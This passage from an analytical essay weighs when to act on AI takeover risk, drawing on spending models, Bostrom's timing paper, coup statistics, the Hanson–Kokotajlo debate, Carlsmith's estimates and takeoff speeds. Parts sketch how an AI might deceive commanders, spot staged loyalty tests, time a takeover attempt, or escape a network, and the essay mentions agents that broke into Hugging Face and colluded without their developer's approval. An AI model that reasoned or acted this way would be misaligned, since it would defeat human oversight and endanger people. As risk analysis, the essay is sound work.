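A year later, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumed that AI would be developed and calculated how much to spend on protection against it. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of national output per head. The paper's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Half of that risk is avoidable, and spending one year's national output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then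 to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or when money barely reduces it. With his other main values unchanged, optimal spending is zero at a risk of 0.1%.

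Jones supports his conclusion with a comparison to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to fight a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, replies that in the pandemic both the deaths and the costs of preventing them were clear. An AI catastrophe is more speculative, and the benefit of spending to prevent it is less clear. This objection is serious because the figure for how much risk a year's output would remove is an assumption with no data behind it. For the United States, 15.8% of output is more than $4 trillion a year, and nobody has shown how AI safety work could use that much.

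Lashkari also points out that the model leaves out learning, which is the main reason to wait. Someone could accept Jones's total and still want to save the money until researchers knew what to do with it. Saving works only if enough time is left to spend the money. In Jones's model, the best share to spend each year is 10.2% if the danger is 20 years away and 16.9% if it is five years away.

### The lives that delay would cost

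Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, examines the harm that delaying it could do in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might find cures for most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now.

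His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If the technology kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is slightly more than 40. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

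Societies can delay superintelligence rather than launch it now or never, so Bostrom adds safety research that reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as this research saves more expected years of life than ordinary deaths take away. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and rate of progress. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months when it starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. The best delay is shorter if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Valuing future years less can also change the answer. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's model favours an immediate launch if future years are not discounted, but a wait of 29 years if people discount them by 3% a year.

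In his later models, Bostrom comes close to Hanson's view that people learn most from concrete systems. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system, when researchers can examine it directly. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. In one version, researchers keep testing the system during the pause, and the developer launches it earlier if the tests go well and later if they go badly. This gives the pause option value, which Bostrom notes is lost if the people in charge won't let the results change their decision.

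He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Pausing too early might make people less willing to pause again when it would help. If hardware kept improving during a pause, AI capabilities might make a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ended. He does not recommend a policy.

The main reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns whose interests count. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on the forum LessWrong objects that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom answers that he would not endorse this narrow stance all things considered, but that it could be part of a fuller view. The choice of stance matters a great deal. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long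 delay can be best, provided it lowers the risk of extinction.

Most of these calculations also leave out the loss of self-government. They count deaths, so a takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would barely change the results unless it also made their lives much worse. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and concludes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%. People who care about governing themselves have no reason to accept that inference. His plan to pause late also assumes that researchers can safely hold and study a very capable system before its release. The break-ins of 2026, which began in developers' own tests, make that assumption more doubtful.

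Even selfish people might want more caution than a developer does, since they differ in age, health and wealth. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch and lose least if it goes wrong. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept still more. It also concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because some people would launch sooner if their system were safer.

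### Pascal's wager

In the two-period model, the case for acting now strengthens as L grows. If L includes everyone who might ever live, it may be too large to put a number on. In that case, acting now is the better choice at any takeover probability above zero, unless a timely warning is certain. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite heavenly reward outweighs any finite sacrifice religious belief requires. Hanson made the comparison in 2023, complaining that people worried about AI use a tiny risk of a nightmare to justify large cuts in AI progress. He thought they also assumed the same progress would come later, while he feared it might never come.

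Hanson is right about arguments that rely on the size of L alone, because they would apply to any danger someone can imagine and so can't help us choose among dangers. Acting early can also cause enormous losses. Suppose early action has a probability h of causing a disaster as bad as L. For example, a slowdown might give the lead to a less careful developer, or a worldwide enforcement body might become a tyranny. When L is very large, c and c′ no longer matter, and the choice depends on whether h is smaller than p(1 − q), the probability of a takeover without timely warning. If p is 5% and q is 0.9, that probability is 0.5%. A research grant almost certainly carries less risk than that, but a global halt enforced by a powerful new authority might not.

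Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means planning for the worst plausible probability. This favours early action if only p is uncertain. But h is uncertain too, and a planner who assumes the worst about both may have no safe choice.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a better case that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They agree that the argument from future generations goes too far, because it implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction, and democratic governments cannot adopt such a policy. But they argue that the extra spending is justified even under standard cost-benefit analysis, which puts a finite price on the lives of existing people. Jones, for example, gives future generations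 no weight in the main calculation of his spending model and still arrives at large sums.

The answer then depends on whether p is tiny. Householders insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and people don't regard that as Pascal's wager. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those odds, early action can be worthwhile even if the potential loss is finite. Lashkari doubts that such surveys are reliable, partly because people tend to misjudge small probabilities and the wording of a question affects the answer. If the true probability were one in a million, early action in the two-period model would be worth at most 0.001, and giving up the original 10 for it would be absurd. Hanson's objection is therefore strong if a takeover is as improbable as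 he believes, but weak if the surveyed researchers are even roughly right.

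## What the record of coups implies

Hanson likens losing control of an AI to a coup. He thinks owners and governments keep the danger of coups tolerable with their usual methods, and that coups seldom threaten outsiders. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he sees no reason to worry more about someone losing a firm or an army "to an AI than to a human or group of humans". If he is right, the history of coups can serve as a rough forecast for AI. That requires human losses of control to have been as mild as he believes, and AI systems to escape control in roughly the way people do.

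### How often coups happen

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain a widely used list of coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow, so the totals may soon change.

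*Coups and regimes*, a statistical study of the list up to 2023, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. That is about one attempt for every 25 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) also counts more than 490 attempts.

The eleven countries with the most coup attempts account for almost a third of the total. Bolivia had 23 and Argentina 20. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, which describes an earlier edition of the data, reports that all the attempts up to 2015 took place in just 96 countries. Coups are also more common under military regimes, which make up 5.6% of the country-years in *coups and regimes* but had more than 22% of the coups, about four times the average rate. Dominant-party regimes had fewer coups than their share of country-years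 would suggest.

The frequency of coups has also changed over time. TRT World's *1950 to 2023* reports about four coups a year in Africa between 1960 and 2000, and about two a year from then until 2019. Powell told Index on Censorship that Africa had 13 attempts between 2021 and 2023, eight of them successful. That is again more than four attempts a year. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful African military takeovers between 2020 and December 2025. A forecast made in 2019 from the rate since 2000 would have predicted about half as many attempts as Africa had between 2021 and 2023.

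These figures also depend on what researchers count as a coup. Powell and Thyne began with 14 earlier datasets and rejected some 800 alleged coups. In 167 cases nobody had openly challenged the executive, usually because the event was only a plot or a rumour. Another 52 were self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers that the law denies him. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival list covering 1945 to early 2026, includes 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%.

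For AI, leaving out self-coups matters most. Hanson imagines an AI that already commands an army, with its government's permission, and then ignores the government. This resembles a self-coup more than a revolt by soldiers, so the usual coup statistics omit some of the closest parallels. Under the seven-day rule, a junta that falls after a month also counts as a success, whereas an AI takeover is lasting by definition. The figures for successful coups therefore include many events that would be only a bounded loss of control if an AI had caused them.

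### Harm to outsiders

Hanson's claim that outsiders have little to fear is only partly true of human coups. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that coups tend to lead to more coups, and the recent African wave included two in Burkina Faso within a year. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani overthrew an elected president in 2023 and promised to defeat the jihadist groups fighting there. Instead, casualties rose to almost 2,000 in 2025, the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou reports in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Some of these groups also fight in neighbouring countries, so Niger's failure to contain them endangers people there too.

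Even so, none of the 245 successful coups gave anyone control of the world, or anything close to it. Each time, the plotters seized one state, while other states survived with their own armies. This is the best evidence for Hanson's view, but it depends on those armies being outside the plotters' control.

The methods that prevent coups also have drawbacks. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* describes how the juntas of the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, protect themselves by purging officers, banning political parties and relying on foreign troops. In Niger, Tchiani gives the best equipment and the safest postings to the Presidential Guard, which he commanded for twelve years, while regular soldiers at the front run short of ammunition. Their anger appears to have driven the attempt against him in August 2026. In stable democracies, armies accept civilian authority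 by law and habit. If "usual methods" means those habits, a society that wants to rely on them for AI has to find out whether its AI systems have anything similar.

### Why coups succeed

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Most officers want to be on the winning side, so they join the coup or stand aside if they expect it to succeed, and resist if they expect it to fail. Plotters win by making success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, this may involve bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected.

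A broadcast helps because officers who hear it know that their colleagues have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this idea to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Singh's account also explains why generals succeed more often than sergeants. A general can summon other commanders and issue orders through normal channels, while a sergeant has to capture a radio station to reach them.

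The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* doubts that messaging matters so much. Singh argues that plotters in Ghana nearly succeeded in 1967 because they controlled the flow of information. The reviewer points out that the attempt failed when officers loyal to the government arrested them, which suggests that loyalty was more important. In the 2026 attempt in Niger, mutineers who were mostly young soldiers from the front fought near the airport, the presidential palace and the public television station, and lost after Russian forces came to the government's aid. This case does not settle the matter, because Singh could explain the defeat by the mutineers' low rank and the reviewer could explain it by the loyal and well-armed guard.

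Either explanation makes an AI in high command more worrying than an AI in a junior post. A system that drafts a general's orders and summarises reports for him would be well placed to create a false impression of what other units were doing. Copies of a single system might not need to bluff each other, since each could predict fairly well what the others would do. Overseers also have an advantage, because they can test a copy in many staged conspiracies to see whether it joins, which they can't do with a human officer. But these tests are useful only if the system can't tell them from a real conspiracy.

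Human plotters also choose when to act. In *coups and regimes*, an attempt is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, where p is the chance of success, B the gain from success and C the loss from failure. If B and C are equal, plotters need a better than 50% chance of success, which roughly fits a record in which half of all attempts succeed. An AI system might weigh success and failure differently. If developers were about to replace it, it would lose little by failing. If it valued success nine times as much as it feared failure, it would try whenever its chance of success exceeded 10%, and many attempts would fail. A patient system that expected to gain power over time might instead wait until it was almost certain to win, in which case a long period without attempts would be poor evidence of safety.

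### Managers who stop answering to owners

No comparable count exists for firms, partly because managers rarely need to seize control. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found that managers already controlled 44% of the 200 largest American non-financial companies, because shares were spread among too many owners for them to act together. Those companies kept making goods and paying dividends. Economists have since studied how pay, boards and the threat of a buyout keep such managers acting largely in shareholders' interests.

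Fraud gives a better idea of what owners fail to see. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under closer scrutiny. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) used the misconduct that emerged to estimate how much normally stays hidden. They concluded that only a third of corporate frauds come to light, that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, and that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of shares annually. The size of these losses supports Hanson on the damage, because economies grow despite them. The low rate of detection goes against his taxi-firm example, in which the owners quickly notice that something is wrong.

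Open defiance is rarer. In June 2020 the board of Arm China, a joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu. He refused to leave and kept the company seal, which Chinese companies use to authorise documents, and the owners needed almost two years to remove him. At OpenAI in November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

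Both boards had the formal power to dismiss their chief executive, but one lacked the company seal and the other lacked the cooperation of its staff. If AI systems did most of a company's work, the outcome of a similar dispute would depend on whose instructions they followed. Neither dispute did much harm to outsiders, as Hanson would expect, but the managers at both companies had no way to use force against the courts or the police.

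### From a base rate to a forecast

If an event has probability r each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n. At the base rate for successful coups, about 2% per country-year, an average country would have a 45% chance of suffering one within 30 years. That estimate isn't credible for Norway, so a sensible forecaster would use a narrower reference class, such as rich democracies. But narrower classes contain fewer past cases, and the narrowest class for AI takeover contains none.

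Suppose AI systems run 1,000 ventures of equal size that together make up the economy, and each venture has a 1% chance every year of escaping its owners' control. If the failures are independent and the owners replace the ventures they lose, about ten fail in an average year and perhaps twenty in a bad one. Society would lose about 1% of its economy annually, which would be expensive but bearable, much like corporate fraud.

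Now suppose that all 1,000 ventures run the same AI model, and a flaw in it would make them all fail together. Each year there is a 1% chance of losing everything, so the average yearly loss is still 1%. But the chance of losing everything within 30 years is now about 26%. Intermediate cases are more realistic, since all the ventures will share some flaws, while other flaws will depend on how each venture uses its system.

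| Share of each venture's risk that comes from common flaws | Average yearly loss | Chance of losing everything within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Practically zero |
| One tenth | About 1% | 3% |
| Half | About 1% | 14% |
| All | 1% | 26% |

Yearly averages are therefore almost no help in estimating the danger of a takeover. A regulator who observed ten unrelated failures a year could not tell whether the first row or the second applied, because the common flaw would have no visible effect in most 30-year periods.

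Competition between suppliers helps if their systems fail for different reasons. With ten unrelated models, each running 100 ventures, there is a 95% chance that at least one model fails within 30 years and a tenth of the economy leaves human control. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is negligible. Such a society would probably suffer a disaster, but it could respond because humans would still control nine-tenths of the economy.

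Computers already fail together in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed some 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. People repaired most of the damage within days because the machines were broken but were not working against them. Coups have no close equivalent to this kind of shared failure, since news of a successful coup may encourage plotters elsewhere but does not automatically make officers in other countries rebel.

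### Copies and replaceable people

Human plotters need other people's cooperation, and Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. A ruler whose army, civil service and workforce consisted of loyal AI systems could ignore a strike and get rid of his allies after the coup.

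Forethought estimates that if AI systems used computing power as efficiently as human brains do, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. The whole workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, so a plotter would not have to recruit its members one by one. A plotter might not need to win over or defeat a whole army either, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

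Forethought focuses mainly on humans who use AI to seize power, but the same mechanism would help misaligned systems acting for themselves. The coup plotters Singh describes have to persuade officers who might betray them. An AI system that already operated the weapons and relayed the orders would have far fewer people to persuade, and those people would have less time to notice the attempt.

None of this is possible yet on the scale that Forethought describes. Forethought says the risks depend on capabilities far beyond those of 2025, and loyal AI workforces and hidden loyalties matter only once armies and governments deploy the systems. Until then, an AI that wanted to hold territory would have to pay, deceive or threaten human helpers, and any of them could report it. The record of coups is therefore a better guide to the present than to a future in which machines do most of the fighting.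 As governments automate their armies, they can measure how much of an army could still function if its human members refused to obey.

Forethought's remedies include buying military AI from several independent suppliers and ensuring that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would preserve some of the separation between forces that makes human coups hard. They would work less well against a flaw that all the suppliers' systems share, as the 1,000 ventures show.

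### Conquest instead of coups

In an online exchange with Hanson after the 2022 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, suggested that AI might resemble European colonial conquest more than a coup. European powers fought one another constantly, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves. A Native American leader who reasoned that his people could sign treaties and rely on the balance of power for protection, as a small European state did, would have been disastrously wrong.

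Kokotajlo expected AI systems to do something similar even if they had different designs, owners and aims. He argued that they would all differ more from humans than from one another, so they would have an obvious reason to ally against humans. Some might ally with humans for a time, but human allies would become a burden as the systems grew stronger. The systems might also have no conflict to begin with if they were copies of one model or had similar training. His argument did not require a foom (a sudden, runaway increase in AI capability), and he pointed out that other researchers who expected gradual progress were also worried.

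Hanson replied that he could believe AI systems would become powerful but saw no reason for them to form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had compared humanity's position to that of horses, which lost out to humans. Hanson answered that horses had never built humans or brought them into a horse society where each human started out working for a particular horse. People will build AI systems and put each one to work for someone, so its first ties will be to a human employer rather than to other machines.

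Kokotajlo answered with a thought experiment. Atlantis is an island empire with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs that no army can climb. Europeans discover it in 1500 and come only with the Atlanteans' permission, as traders, craftsmen, servants and slaves. For religious reasons, Atlanteans may use European tools but may not learn European languages or understand European ideas. By 1800 the Europeans have gradually come to outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and to run almost the whole economy, including its research. Kokotajlo thought it wildly implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

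History has cases that resemble Atlantis. The sultans of Egypt bought boys from abroad and trained them as slave soldiers, the Mamluks, who overthrew the dynasty in 1250 and ruled for more than 250 years. The English East India Company began as a trading firm that needed the permission of Indian rulers and came to govern much of the country, largely with Indian soldiers. Both groups took power even though they began in service. Hanson could answer that most servants, slaves and foreign merchants have never seized a state, and that the Mamluks were unusual because their masters gave them the army.

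Kokotajlo's class also includes only cases in which the weaker side lost. Japan faced the same European powers and kept its independence, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896. Both bought foreign weapons, and Japan later mastered the science behind them. The religious laws prevent the Atlanteans from mastering that science, and Kokotajlo added those laws to represent his belief that humans won't be able to keep up with AI research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can continue to understand the systems they depend on, perhaps with help from AI systems they trust.

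There is still little evidence about coalitions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated without their developer's approval, but they all belonged to one company and were in one test. Hanson's claim is about systems that serve rival owners, and the break-in reveals little about what those would do. Kokotajlo's timetable will soon provide a partial test, since he thought in 2022 that a catastrophe would probably come in 2027 or 2028.

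### Estimates of the probability

A forecaster can divide the path to takeover into steps and estimate the probability of each, instead of choosing one reference class. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have occurred.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI agents that plan strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
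| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%, and he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The record of coups bears mainly on the fifth step, since it concerns what happens after somebody has lost control. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's other figures but thought rival systems and armies would almost always contain the damage might put that step at 4%. The product would then fall to about 0.5%, and waiting would be the better choice in the two-period model's main example, no matter how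 poor the warning.

Multiplying many steps can also produce an estimate that is too low. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and a forecaster may overlook other routes to the same outcome or forget how much one step's success should raise confidence in the next. Carlsmith's method is most useful for showing two people which step they disagree about.

Surveys and public statements give higher figures than Hanson's reasoning would support. In the survey that Jones cites, the median estimate was 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told CBS in April 2025 that the chance of AI taking over was "sort of 10 to 20 percent". That September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really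 badly" at 25%, though he did not limit this to takeover.

None of these people has a record of forecasting AI takeovers, because there have been none. Their answers may depend heavily on which comparison seems natural to them. Severin Field (2025), in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument that an AI would attempt a takeover, so an average across such a survey combines people who have considered that argument with many who have never met it.

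## Whether dangerous AI would arrive suddenly or gradually

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and people who want to start early is about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. In an interview with AI Impacts, Hanson explained why lumpiness matters by supposing that human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one unpredictable breakthrough, it has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving in any given year, including next year, so preparation has to start now. If it depends on many small advances, it might take 10% more or less time than expected, but people can see it coming.

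A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk of an early surprise falls. Suppose AI requires a fixed number of breakthroughs, one after another, each of which could happen at any moment. The average wait for the whole series is still 200 years.

| Breakthroughs needed | Standard deviation of the arrival date | Chance of arrival within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 141 years | 1.8% |
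| 4 | 100 years | 0.08% |
| 100 | 20 years | Practically zero |

Hanson's margin of 10% corresponds to about a hundred steps. But the table assumes people know how far they have to go. Hanson conceded that if they have no idea, the date is fairly random even when the steps are small. In 2019 he thought experienced researchers could at least tell they were not close.

Small steps are also reassuring only when many remain. If the average wait is 20 years instead of 200, dangerous AI that is a hundred steps away would probably arrive within a few years of that average. Anyone whose preparations take 15 years would then have to begin soon, even though a surprise is unlikely.

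### The foom scenario

In Yudkowsky's scenario, familiar computers are improving slowly when one team builds a system that is better than its creators at designing AI. The system improves its own design, and the improved version finds further changes that the earlier one missed. It also buys or steals access to more computers and runs more copies of itself. Within weeks, or even hours, it is far ahead of every other system and takes whatever serves its goals before any government can respond.

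In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains in design and are only three or four times as large, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. He also compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The pile did little until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other atom to split. After that, the reaction grew by itself.

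*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* uses the same comparison to explain why earlier false alarms about automation are not reassuring, because how a pile behaves below the threshold tells us little about how it will behave above it. This makes the theory hard to test in advance unless someone can measure how close AI development is to the threshold.

Bostrom gave the idea a more general form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it, weighted by the quality of that effort, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If the system supplies most of the effort itself and the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence I grows exponentially. If the difficulty instead falls in inverse proportion to I, dI/dt is proportional to I², and I becomes infinite in a finite time. A real system would reach some limit, but it might improve very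 quickly before then. Bostrom thought that a takeoff would probably be explosive if it happened.

Bostrom also expected a new system to find unused resources, such as spare computers and a vast library of text that earlier machines could not understand. Developers have since used up much of that reserve. They train their models on a large part of the internet from the start, and they already buy as many advanced chips as they can. Better algorithms would therefore have to contribute more to a sudden takeoff today than to the one Bostrom described.

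Hanson also thinks that people who expect foom underestimate the rest of the world. A venture that produced one ten-thousandth of world output would need about 13 doublings to match everyone else combined. That would take three months at one doubling a week, but at one a year, rivals would have 13 years to copy its methods. Hanson wrote in 2023 that the venture would have to keep its key innovation from rivals throughout, while managing its own enormous growth.

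*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligence could build its own economy and would easily coordinate itself. One commenter objected that the system becomes superintelligent only at the end of its growth, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control the early stages.

### Hanson's evidence for small steps

Hanson told AI Impacts that citations are one of the most concrete measures of lumpiness, because if a few ideas accounted for most of a field's progress, their papers should receive most of its citations. The most-cited papers receive a fairly small share, and the pattern is the same in every field, including mathematics. Industrial innovation looks similar. In a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program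 that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, was a jump, but said it was not an unusual one by the standards of the previous 70 years of computing.

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which may be a poor guide to how much it improves a machine. A record of mostly small steps also doesn't rule out an occasional large one. In a study published in 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for such steps and found ten, including nuclear weapons, that each delivered more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Large jumps are therefore rare but possible, and anyone worried about a permanent loss has to consider them.

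In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson adds that jumps in narrow technologies average out over a category as broad as "mental tasks". This averaging works when the jumps are unrelated, but a single training run can improve a general AI model at programming, translation and mathematics, so some of the gains will arrive together.

He also doubts that intelligence has a simple essence that one team could discover. He thinks minds, like firms and biological organisms, work well because they contain many specialised tools. On the comparison with chimpanzees, he agrees with researchers who believe that several modest improvements, such as better imitation and finer control of the mouth, allowed humans to pass skills on and build on them. On this view, the takeoff came from culture, without a great change in the brain's architecture.

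This is good evidence against a single secret of intelligence, but it doesn't show that small improvements must have small effects. On Hanson's own account, modest changes carried humans over a threshold, and they then overtook every other species. That took a very long time by the standards of modern technology, and the advantage spread through whole populations instead of staying with one person.

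His last piece of evidence, from 2023, is that innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy, which he says is why growth has been so steady. He counted the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the three exceptions. Each probably depended on one underlying innovation, but large parts of the world then grew together. If the pattern continues, he expects another transition in the next few centuries, most likely to an economy dominated by AI. It would last roughly a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal misaligned systems.

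*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether growth trends can settle the matter. Nobody would use them to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction, because the answer depends on how bombs work. This is a fair warning against relying on trends alone, but it gives no estimate of how fast an AI might improve. When a commenter complained about this, the author replied that effective designs for planning are probably simple and so may not be far away, which is a conjecture about algorithms nobody has found.

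### Fast progress without a jump

Hanson asked why early work on control would be especially valuable if AI progress does not come in unusually large jumps. It would be valuable because preparation takes time and steady progress can be very fast.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, which no large economy has sustained. Christiano, who expects a gradual transition, argued that developers would build very useful but imperfect systems before overwhelmingly powerful ones, so the world would already be changing quickly when the most dangerous systems arrived.

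Under Hanson's own forecast, societies would have little time to act once his transition is complete. He expects the world economy to double every few months afterwards, and thinks an even faster stage might follow within a year or two. If the economy doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold while a parliament spent two years passing a law.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that feedback loops could transform society over five to 20 years, even without superintelligence or a sudden jump in AI capabilities ("foom"). In one such loop, more capable systems earn more revenue, which developers spend on chips and data to build still more capable systems.

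A smooth improvement can also have sudden effects. Suppose that breaking out of a secure network takes 100 steps and that an AI agent fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in less than 1% of attempts. At 99% it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. Its developers might see two modest improvements in reliability while its chance of breaking out rose from negligible to very high.

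None of this helps Hanson's opponents much if AI is a century away, since people could still wait for decades and then prepare.

### Losing control by degrees

*What Failure Looks Like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a gradual transition could go wrong. In this scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, but many things that matter are hard to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes without preventing more crime, and an AI adviser might make clients feel well informed while leaving them mistaken. Because each system seems useful, people rely on it more and gradually lose the ability to see what is happening or to correct it.

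In a second version of the story, some AI systems learn to seek influence because doing so helps them do well in training. They behave well while they are weak. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts society, many systems fail together, and people cannot regain control. People lose control suddenly, but this is possible because they have grown dependent on the systems over years.

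Hanson first thought Christiano was saying that smarter agents are harder to control, and disagreed. Christiano replied that he had meant something else. Hanson then took Christiano's worry to be about the redistribution of wealth, and told AI Impacts that he saw no reason this would require especially early effort.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control to AI systems without a sudden advance or any system planning a takeover. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. People's losses of influence reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it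 to influence laws and public opinion, which in turn affect who controls the economy.

The argument is strongest where people's influence depends on their work. Governments funded by oil revenue often pay less attention to their citizens than governments funded by taxes. But people also have influence through votes, property and courts, and retired people keep much of their political power although few of them work. A society in which everyone owned a share of the AI economy might resist the process for a long time.

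Gradual change gives people many chances to intervene, which favours waiting. But intervening may become harder over time, because firms that keep humans in charge could lose business to firms that do not. A rule that reserves certain decisions for humans is much easier to introduce before anyone has built an organisation that cannot work without AI.

### Time horizons and capability scores

Since 2025, researchers have had better ways to measure the speed of progress. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, gives AI models tasks and records how long humans took to complete the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the trend as a doubling every four months, which amounts to eightfold growth in a year.

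This steady growth looks more like Hanson's small steps than a single leap. But by May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When the best models approach that limit, the chart can fail to show either a slowdown or an acceleration.

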